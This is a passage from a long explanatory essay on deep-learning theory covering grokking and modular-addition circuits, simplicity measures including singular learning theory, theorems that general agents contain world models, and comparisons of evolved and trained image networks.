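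The network scores 113 candidates and outputs the best, but this isn't a search, because its middle layer already contains the angle of a + b, which determines the answer. Image classifiers, which Hubinger and colleagues don't count as optimizers, also work out the answer before they score the candidates. Describing the network as having a goal would add nothing, since "it adds modulo 113" predicts its outputs perfectly. In this case, training produced a compact general method that is a fixed calculation.

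### The build-up before the jump

Test accuracy rises suddenly, but the rotation circuit develops gradually. Nanda and colleagues tracked it with two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only the five key frequencies left in its outputs, so it falls as the rotation circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed from the outputs, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

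During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the examples. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its training and test losses barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was switching to the rotation circuit even for examples it had already memorised. Test loss dropped suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the network lost its memorised answers. Until then, the memorising part had presumably been adding wrong answers on unseen pairs.

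Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. For example, researchers had to know which five frequencies the network would end up using before they could calculate restricted loss. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen.

They attribute the switch to weight decay, because the sum of the squared weights fell while the circuit was forming and fell faster during the clean-up. With less weight decay, their networks took much longer to generalise. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks didn't grok at all.

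### Why the amount of data matters

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why weight decay should favour the general circuit. A network that gets every training example right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training strengthens whichever circuit produces the most confidence for a given weight norm. The researchers call such a circuit efficient.

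A memorising circuit has to store something for every new example, while a general circuit already gives the right answer. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching a certain level of confidence takes a squared norm of 700 for the general circuit and 0.5 per training pair for the memorising circuit. With 1,000 pairs, the memorising circuit needs 500, so weight decay favours it. With 3,800 pairs, it needs 1,900, so weight decay favours the general circuit. The two are equal at 1,400 pairs. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so it doesn't change this threshold.

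To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. In these networks, the norm needed for a given confidence increased with the number of examples, while in networks that used only the general circuit it stayed the same. Results varied a lot between runs, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than some general ones.

The theory also predicted that a network could lose a general rule it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they answered perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero, an effect they call ungrokking. As predicted, this threshold didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. Ordinary forgetting seems an unlikely explanation, since the later training contained no new examples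 and all the remaining ones fit the general rule.

Near the threshold, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits. The researchers did 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, a range they judged to be slightly above the typical threshold. At least six runs settled at intermediate accuracy, including one that reached 83%.

The delay depends on learning speed as well as efficiency. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues found grokking only when the general circuit was also slower to learn. When both circuits developed at the same speed, test performance improved immediately. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) shows that multiplying the initial weights by a larger factor can also turn steady learning into grokking, even with the same training data, architecture and regularisation. The delay is useful for observing competition between two solutions, but a network can come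 to rely on a general rule without it.

### Clocks and pizzas

Training doesn't always produce the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They call the rotation method the Clock. In networks whose attention couldn't vary with the input, they found another method, which they call the Pizza.

The Pizza method also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the positions of the two inputs instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 is on the line from the centre to 3. The point halfway between 1 and 5 is on the same line, but closer to the centre. Both pairs add up to 6. On a clock, 9 and 9 also add up to 6, and their average is at 9, directly opposite 3. The line through 3 and 9 therefore stands for the answer 6, and every other answer has its own line.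 The network needs to find the line closest to the average, and doing so divides the circle into slices.

This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, but the answers are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness when they reduced a Pizza network to a single circle and its accuracy was only 32.8%. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

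The Clock method must multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers can compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened attention, networks switched from the Pizza method to the Clock method, and wider networks switched only at higher attention strengths. Both methods give the same answers, so which one counts as simpler depends on which operations the network can perform easily.

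Many networks seem to have used neither. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by a strict test. With two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain how most of them worked. These figures include networks with deliberately weakened attention, so they don't measure how common circles are in ordinary transformers.

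*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons responds to numbers about four apart, which narrows down the answer in roughly the same way, and other groups with different spacings narrow it down further. Whether training finds one algorithm or several therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

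### Small norms and short programs

Varma and colleagues count a solution as simple if it needs a small weight norm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also use the norm to explain grokking. Training loss is low whenever the norm is large enough, but test loss is low only within a limited range of norms. A network that starts above this range can fit its training data early and generalise only after its weights have shrunk. They used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

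Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run with the million-step delay. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression and other models that aren't neural networks. They suggest it can happen wherever both error and complexity guide the learning, which leaves open how complexity should be measured.

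Another approach counts a solution as simple if it has a short description. *Deep learning as program synthesis* suggests that deep learning succeeds because it searches, in effect, for short programs that explain the data. The essay compares this with Solomonoff induction, an ideal, uncomputable prediction method that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. It treats grokking as supporting evidence, but says it hasn't shown that training is consistently biased towards simplicity.

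The amount of data needed for grokking is hard to reconcile with program length in an ordinary programming language. The 104-bit program for addition is shorter than a list of answers once the list has 16 entries, but Varma and colleagues put the threshold for their networks at well over a thousand. If description length sets a threshold of around 1,500 pairs, the rule must take about 10,000 bits to write in whatever "language" the network uses.

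Power and colleagues also found short rules that their networks did not learn. One was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which takes only slightly more characters to write than addition. The networks failed to generalise within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. A short formula can be hard to express in a network's weights, and even when it isn't hard to express, gradient descent may not reach it. Musat's theorem relating norms to program length doesn't establish which solution training will reach.

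### Volume and singular learning theory

A solution could also count as simple because many settings of the weights produce it. Wentworth used this idea to argue that training should favour solutions that depend on fewer weights. This kind of simplicity is closely related to description length. A 10-bit code can specify a solution that occupies 1/1,024 of the space of possible weights, because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 regions of that size. The description length depends on the architecture, so a rule that is short in Python can be long for a transformer.

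But a solution's volume measures only how likely randomly chosen weights are to produce it. If gradient descent chose at random among all the weights that fit the training data, the general solution should usually appear as soon as the network fitted that data, but in grokking the memorising solution appears first.

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, makes the idea of volume more precise by measuring how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. For a small tolerance ε, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

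Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The weights with a loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller, and λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the other weight can take any value, and the weights with a loss below ε fill a strip of width 2√ε. Making ε 100 times smaller then makes the area only 10 times smaller, so λ is ½. In models where every weight has its own separate effect, λ is half the number of weights, but in neural networks it can be much smaller.

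The theory then gives each solution a score called its free energy:

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss on them, and log is the natural logarithm. A Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates those probabilities on the data, puts more probability on solutions with lower free energy.

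This specifies how the learner trades accuracy against complexity. Suppose one solution has a λ that is lower by 20 but an average loss that is higher by 0.01. With 10,000 examples, its lower λ reduces the complexity term by 20 × log 10,000, or 184, while its extra loss raises the loss term by 100, so the learner favors it. With 100,000 examples, the reduction is 230 and the increase is 1,000, so the learner favors the other solution. The preference changes at just under 20,000 examples. More data therefore shifts the learner toward solutions that are more complex but more accurate.

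In grokking, the memorising and general solutions have nearly the same training loss, so the network should end up with the one that has the lower λ. This can explain the threshold that Varma and colleagues found only if the memorising solution's λ grows with the number of pairs it stores. That seems plausible, since each new pair further constrains the weights.

### Measured complexity

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues used only the training examples to estimate λ while small two-layer networks learned modular addition. On average over 100 runs, λ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on the training examples stayed the same and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. λ kept falling for a while after accuracy on unseen pairs had stopped improving.

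The paper's formulas alone would not have predicted this fall in λ. For addition modulo 53 with 1,024 hidden units, they give a λ of at most about 27,000 for a memorising solution and about 81,000 for a general one, which would suggest a rise. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats one layer's weights as frozen, and a trained network may use far fewer than 1,024 distinct units. The evidence for a move to a simpler solution therefore comes from the measurements.

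λ also increased in proportion to network width, even though networks of every width generalised. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network isn't just a small one with redundant units. So networks that learn the same arithmetic rule can differ in complexity.

They also warn against treating n, the number of examples, as training time. n stays the same throughout grokking, so the free energy can indicate which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, but not when gradient descent will reach it. The connection between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is still unproven.

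Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared λ with the results of a practical compression test. In theory, storing a network to within a loss tolerance of ε takes about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, where d is the number of weights. With a tolerance of 1/1,024, this is 5 bits per weight if λ is half of d, and half a bit if λ is a twentieth of d.

They tested the idea on language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was almost linear over much of training. This is a useful check on the estimates of λ, which are sensitive to the method's settings and can't be compared with known true values in models this large. It doesn't show that training tends to produce a low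 λ. In fact, λ rose as the Pythia models trained, and they became harder to compress.

### When the simpler rule is wrong

A preference for simple solutions helps only if the right rule is simpler than the wrong ones that fit the data. Suppose someone trains a program-learning system only on pairs that add up to less than 113. There are 6,441 of these, about half the table, and ordinary addition fits all of them. Because "a + b" is shorter than "(a + b) % 113", a system that chooses the shortest program will choose ordinary addition and output 150 instead of 37 for 100 + 50. More examples of the same kind won't help, but a single example with a sum of 113 or more would rule out ordinary addition.

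Ungrokking is a real case in which a preference for simplicity favours the wrong solution. The general rule is still correct on every example in the small subset, but memorising the subset requires a smaller weight norm, so training replaces the rule with memorisation. Training performance alone does not reveal the change.

The maze network that sometimes sent its mouse to the top-right corner instead of the cheese may be a similar case, since both destinations fitted its training. But nobody has measured whether "go to the top right" was simpler for that network in any of these senses. Without such a measurement, we could easily explain every mistake by saying the wrong rule must have been simpler.

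### From one rule to many

Modular addition has one exact rule that covers the whole task, and the experimenters knew it beforehand. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and Varma and colleagues expect the circuits for these to differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they develop. Their explanation of the sudden jump in performance requires a gap between efficient general circuits that develop slowly and inefficient memorising circuits that develop quickly. If large models have many intermediate circuits, their performance could improve smoothly even if training still favours efficient ones.

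The training is also very different. The addition network saw the same 3,800 examples about 10,000 times before it generalised, while large models often see each example only once. Training without repetition creates the direct pressure towards generality that Thane Ruthenis described, whether or not there is a separate preference for simplicity.

A large model also cannot replace everything it has memorised with rules. No formula gives a person's birthday from their name, so a model that answers questions about birthdays has to store the dates. This may be partly why λ kept rising in the Pythia models. Even if training always favoured the simplest solution that fits the data, the simplest solution for a varied body of text might contain an enormous number of separate facts.

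Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one small network trained on one task, and their measures apply only to that task. In a language model, researchers usually don't know which rule to look for, or whether the model has learned one.

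## Agents that can pursue many goals

The addition network has only one task. To see what happens when the goals vary, we can count the bits needed to reach different targets in the same world.

Suppose a world has 100 states with 4 actions in each, and a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A policy for reaching one target lists an action for every state. At 2 bits per action, it takes 200 bits, and separate policies for all 100 targets take 20,000. A table of where each action leads has 400 entries of about 6.6 bits each, or about 2,660 bits in total. To choose actions, the system also needs a planner, a program that uses the table to work out the next action toward a given target.

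If the planner takes 1,600 bits, like the path-finder in the maze example, the table and planner together take 4,260 bits however many targets there are. The shared model is then shorter than separate policies only if there are at least 22 targets. But if the network has no recurrence and its planner takes 20,000 bits, as in the earlier example, separate policies are shorter even for all 100 targets.

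The shared model saves more space in larger worlds. With 1,000 states, the policies take 2 million bits and the table takes about 40,000. In Manhattan, with eight directions at every intersection, the policies for all destinations would together take about 63 million bits, compared with 286,000 for the list of streets.

These figures assume that the world has no pattern. If the 100 states form an open 10 × 10 grid, the rule "go to the target's column, then to its row" reaches every target without a table or a planner. Like the wall-following rule in the maze, this rule is shared machinery, but it does not perform a search.

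### Goals that work as bets

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that does well enough on a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that predicts the results of its actions.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. An action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent always sees the current state. The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other state. This last condition excludes Sokoban, where a box in a corner stays there, and chess, where captured pieces don't return.

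The simplest goals are to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, either now, at the next step, or eventually. We can chain these goals into sequences and join sequences with "or". The depth n of the resulting goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

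For every goal up to depth n, an agent with failure rate δ must have at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's chance of success. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choice between two goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of attempts, and a robot can pursue either of two goals. One is to turn left first, then try the door ten times and have it open at most k times. The other is to turn right first, then try the door ten times and have it open more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so its first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

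With k = 2, turning left succeeds 38% of the time and turning right 62%. With k = 3, the figures are 65% and 35%. A robot with δ = 0.1 therefore has to turn right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. We can estimate the door's probability as 3/10 by raising k and watching for the switch. A robot with δ = 0.4 might already switch at k = 2, so we would learn less from its choices.

### How accurate the model must be

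Each attempt adds two sub-goals, and the first turn adds one, so ten attempts need a depth of 21. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, the theorem gives

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n is 51, and 0.053 when n is 201. Halving this bound takes about four times the depth. An agent with δ = 0.9 only has to reach a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it can do this for goals of depth 1,801, the error is still at most about 0.053.

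The bound is much weaker for rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the error can be slightly larger than the probability itself. An agent could treat such an event as impossible and still meet the condition.

When n is 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. Richens and colleagues show that this isn't just a weakness of their method by proving a second theorem, about agents whose goals must all come true immediately after their first action. Such an agent only needs to pick the action most likely to work. If it turns left to reach a certain room, turning left might work 90% of the time and turning right 80%, or turning left might work 2% of the time and turning right 1%.

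The proof uses a world where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of any single probability. The agent may still need a great deal of information about which actions are at least as good as others, but that information isn't a model that could predict what happens next.

The theorems also don't cover the example at the start of this section, because eventually reaching one of 100 targets is a goal of depth 1, as is reaching a destination in Manhattan. The bit count gives a reason to expect a shared model in such cases, but experiments would have to show whether the taxi network has one.

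### Recovering models from small agents

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. Agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each length. The table shows the average error in the probabilities recovered from the agents' choices.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
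|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly helped, presumably because the method was already recovering the agent's own beliefs quite precisely and the remaining error came from the agent's limited experience.

The size of these errors is hard to judge. The paper describes them as averages over every combination of state, action and next state. The 20 probabilities for each action add up to 1, so guessing zero for all of them would give an average error of 0.05, which is lower than most of the figures in the table. The results make more sense if the average covers only the transitions that can happen, where guessing zero would give an average error of at least 0.2.

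All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered fairly good models. However, every agent was built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a model that we know is there, not whether an agent that wasn't built this way would learn one.

### Agents that act at random or can't see

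The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit comes from the either-or goals. An agent that chooses between two bets by tossing a fair coin gets at least half the best possible chance of success, even though nothing can be learned from its choices.

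Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With 25 attempts, the original either-or goal lists every possible sequence of successes and failures, about 33.6 million in all. A goal can instead offer just two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures. The stiff door opens with probability 0.3, so three failures in a row have probability 0.343 and four have probability 0.24. A perfect agent therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. These two choices place the door's probability of opening between 0.276 and 0.318. Richens and colleagues used goals of this form in their experiment, and Cifuentes proves that the error falls roughly as 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

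Surprisingly, the theorem also holds for agents that can't fully observe the world, even if every state looks the same to them. As Cifuentes explains, such an agent can satisfy the goals in the proof by moving at random until it happens to reach the right state and take the right action. It may achieve a goal without being able to tell. Its only real decision is the first one, when it chooses the bet.

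This result depends on two features of the setup. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent has to know probabilities that it could never observe. If the goals referred only to what the agent sees, and every state looked the same, the agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. The setup also has no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that adding one might make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

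### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose an agent consists of a table of answers to bets and a rule for wandering until it reaches the required state. In the 20-state world there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts for each, the table holds 25 yes-or-no answers per combination, or 50,000 bits in total. This agent would pass every test in the original proof, and we could recover all the transition probabilities from its choices. Yet it never predicts the result of an action, compares two plans, or finds a route.

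The table could be much shorter because, for each combination, the answers switch only once as k rises. Recording the switching point takes about 4.7 bits instead of 25. The whole table then takes about 9,400 bits and is in effect a list of rounded probabilities. Pressure towards short descriptions could therefore turn the bets into a compact model, but the theorem gives no reason to think that training applies such pressure.

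Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also conclude that the agent's activations must encode the model, because the activations determine what the agent does. But the activations behind one answer only have to determine one bet, and we get the complete set of probabilities only by collecting many answers. Those probabilities could be spread through the weights without ever all being present in the activations at once.

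An agent that meets the theorem's condition for every goal satisfies the outcome definition, since it reliably reaches its targets from any starting state. Its goals also predict its behaviour well. But the internal-search definition depends on how the agent produces its choices, which the theorem doesn't specify. The partial model of pushes that researchers found in the Sokoban network is better evidence on that point, because they could see from the weights that the network uses it to build a plan.

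General ability can also require more information. In the 100-state world, an agent with one target needs only 200 bits, far fewer than the table of transitions. An agent with all 100 targets needs more, even if it uses the shortest method. Similarly, raising n from 51 to 201 halves the error the bound allows, which takes roughly one more bit for each probability that isn't close to 0 or 1. An agent with many goals may therefore have a shorter description than a list of separate policies, but a longer one than a specialist's.

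### Every good regulator

The idea that success requires a model is much older. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system. The state and the response together produce an outcome. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If two outcomes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. At 0.7 and 0.3 it is 0.88 bits, and when one outcome is certain it is zero.

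Suppose the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but choosing among them at random serves no purpose, so the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed action for each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They accept that other optimal regulators aren't models in this sense, and describe them as unnecessarily complex.

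This is a very weak sense of "model". A roof keeps a room dry in every kind of weather by responding the same way each time. That still counts as one fixed action for each state, so the roof is a model of the weather in this sense. Richens and colleagues make the same objection about regulators that never vary their action. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the theorem and a related principle in control theory define an internal model so loosely that neither is evidence that agents need one.

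Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept that many artificial systems perform tasks without any apparent model. They prove that an observer can nevertheless interpret any successful regulator as having one. Like the goal-description definition, this result does not establish what is inside the system.

### Remembering before the task is known

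Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) objects that the original theorem counts a regulator as a model even if it just copies the system's state to its output. The original proof also assumes that the regulator sees that state perfectly. Wentworth first shows that the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it calculated the probability of each possible state from its observations, then chose its output using only those probabilities. The regulator doesn't have to calculate them internally to behave this way.

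Wentworth gets a stronger result by supposing that information arrives in two rounds. The regulator sees some data, keeps a summary, and later learns which of many "games" it has to play. The summary must be as small as possible but still help with every possible game. If the range of games is wide enough, the smallest sufficient summary is equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states given the data.

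Suppose the regulator summarizes ten flips of the coin from the section on in-context learning, then has to accept or refuse a bet on the next flip. If the bet always has the same odds, the summary only needs to record "accept" or "refuse", which takes 1 bit. If the odds could be anything, the regulator may need the exact number of heads, which takes about 3.5 bits.

The theorem requires optimal decisions and the smallest possible memory, while a transformer can usually look back at the original data. The summary is also a belief about the system's present state, which a regulator could have without a model of how actions change that system. One reader therefore went too far in taking the theorem to show that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use models of their environments.

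Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that people use "world model" for anything from a simulator to a system that predicts both observations and actions, and that even a policy can be said to contain one. Two theorems about world models may therefore be about different things.

### New goals and changed worlds

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that stays close to optimal under a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, a model of what causes what. If the agent is perfectly optimal, the model is exact. The later theorem varies the agent's goals instead of its environment.

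The difference matters when two features of a state occur together. Suppose each state of a house includes whether there is smoke and whether the alarm is ringing. A transition model gives the probability of every combination after each action. The same probabilities could fit a house where smoke sets off the alarm and one where the alarm produces smoke. An agent that only receives new goals can plan equally well in either house. But if someone disconnects the alarm, the agent has to know that this won't get rid of the smoke.

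Richens and colleagues use a more abstract version of this example to argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Here too, wider competence requires more knowledge, regardless of how it affects the form in which the agent stores that knowledge.

### Using the world in place of a model

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) argued that intelligent systems could do without a central model. His mobile robots operated without supervision in ordinary offices. They had many parts working in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and action, and the parts didn't pass representations to one another. Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, since a robot can look at an obstacle on reaching it and doesn't need to remember the obstacle's location. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical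 Perspective* quotes his later remark that critics often accused him of advocating "absolutely no representation".

These robots don't contradict the theorems. They had a limited set of built-in activities, while Richens and colleagues require competence at long sequences of goals that someone else chooses. Wentworth's conditions also don't hold if the robot can look again when it needs the information, because then it doesn't need to store it.

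Looking doesn't help with the bets, however, because the robot at the stiff door has to turn left or right before its first attempt and can't change its choice after seeing how often the door opens. If it could try the door a few times first, it could estimate the probability then, and would need a way to learn about doors more than a model of this one. The theorem's requirement for a model in advance is therefore strongest when an agent has to choose before it can experiment.

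## Image networks with the same output and different internals

The theorems about general agents establish what an agent must know, but two agents that behave identically could store that knowledge in very different ways. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied this by comparing pairs of networks that draw the same picture, one bred by people and the other trained by gradient descent. The networks are small enough to inspect completely. They argue that gradient descent tends to produce disorganized internals even when the output is perfect, and that large models may have the same problem.

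### Two ways to draw a skull

Each network takes the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point in a picture, along with its distance from the centre, and returns the point's colour as three numbers. Running the network at every point produces the whole picture. Each internal neuron also has an activation at every point, so we can draw its activations as a picture too.

The networks only compute a colour and don't search for anything. Saying that one draws a skull describes it better than giving it a goal would, so the networks are relevant only to whether general ability produces compact internal representations.

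Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures, each generated by a small neural network that could grow over generations. The site showed a user 15 pictures at a time, and the user picked one or more as parents. It then made the next generation by randomly changing the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Users could choose whatever looked interesting. In the lineage that led to a picture of a skull, the pictures became symmetrical long before they looked like a skull.

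Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull on a 256 × 256 grid. The two networks' pictures look identical.

In the evolved network, symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, individual neurons produce irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output.

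The experimenters also varied one weight at a time. One weight in the evolved network opens and closes the skull's mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, they found only meaningless distortions. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. For example, one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the apple.

The trained network's features might be well organized but spread across combinations of neurons. To check this, Kumar and colleagues redrew its activations along their main directions of variation, but the results looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed random combinations of weights, which still produced coherent variations in the evolved network and distortions in the trained one.

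### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts, and entangled if features that should be independent affect each other. In the trained apple network, for example, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

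The absolute value of x, which is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), gives a simple example of fracture. One network could add the two parts and multiply the sum by a weight k. Another could multiply the parts by separate weights, k₁ and k₂, before adding them. If all three weights are 1, the networks' outputs are identical. Raising k to 2 steepens both sides of the graph, but raising k₁ to 2 steepens only the right side. The second network is fractured because it stores the slope twice.

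A unified representation is usually more compact than a fractured one because it avoids duplication. But Kumar and colleagues point out that compression doesn't guarantee factoring. The shortest network that draws a skull with a closed mouth might have no weight that opens the mouth, because the picture contains no information about how mouths move.

### From a skull to a large model

The picture is the network's entire output, so Kumar and colleagues compare it to a language model's complete behaviour. If perfect behaviour is compatible with fractured internals, a model's high scores don't show that its internals are well organized. This part of the argument is sound, but it shows only that large models could be fractured.

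Kumar and colleagues argue that large language models probably have fractured internal representations, and cite GPT-3's uneven arithmetic as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but got the total wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but the researchers accept that its answers don't show whether its arithmetic became unified or merely covers more cases. GPT-3's mistakes are ambiguous too, because a model could have a single procedure for addition and sometimes fail to use it.

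The skull is also a poor test of whether general ability leads to compactness. The training data gave the right colour at every point, and nothing rewarded the network for being able to draw a second skull. The network was trained without weight decay, which Nanda and colleagues found their addition networks needed to grok. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually represents symmetry only once. That would be a much better test, but they leave it for future work.

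Three pictures are also a small sample, chosen from thousands that users had found interesting. An earlier study by Huizinga and colleagues found that separate controls for natural features were common in Picbreeder networks, so the three evolved networks probably aren't unusual. But we can't infer from three pictures how often gradient descent produces fractured networks on other tasks.

The comparison also changes several things at once. The evolved networks grew gradually, had unusual wiring, and never had a fixed target. More importantly, Picbreeder's users always chose among pictures made by randomly changing a network, so a network whose offspring were all ruined would have had no descendants. Picbreeder therefore selected for networks that change in ways people like, while gradient descent selected only for the right colours. Varying single weights measures roughly the property that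 Picbreeder selected for.

Kumar and colleagues think the fixed target may matter more than the learning algorithm. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolution, without people guiding it, to reproduce particular Picbreeder pictures. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals.

### Separating the possible causes

Later experiments changed some of these conditions separately. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring but trained new weights by gradient descent. Some neurons became symmetrical, but the network was less organized than the original.

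They also started with an ordinary trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining the network each time. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more symmetrical features. To score the result, they changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods scored zero with the same number of weights, while this method scored above zero on all three pictures.

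A weight that does almost nothing would also pass this test, so the score measures robustness better than it measures factoring. Still, it suggests that networks with equally few weights can be organized very differently. Even a fractured network can be compact compared with a list of the picture's pixel colours. For a 256 × 256 picture, that list has 196,608 numbers, about 36 times as many as the 5,477 weights in the unpruned network.

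*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with vision-language models. In one of the resulting skull networks, changing single weights altered the picture smoothly and usually left it looking like a skull, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or an eye. Human choices may therefore matter for factoring, although the comparison is less certain because this was a different skull.

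Gradient descent can also produce more regular internals if the training rewards them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations. They trained the first network both to do its task and to make its activations easy to reconstruct. It drew nearly the same butterfly as an ordinary network, but its neurons were much more regular.

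They also tried the method on division modulo 97. The median run reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone, not counting the training of the second network. Still, this result links regular internals to competence on unseen inputs, which a single picture can't do.

### What a unified network can keep

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether a network's internal organization affects later learning. Their first task used the absolute value function. They trained networks only on positive inputs, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps for 20 rounds, and then measured the error on negative inputs. A unified network they built by hand forgot much less than networks trained from scratch.

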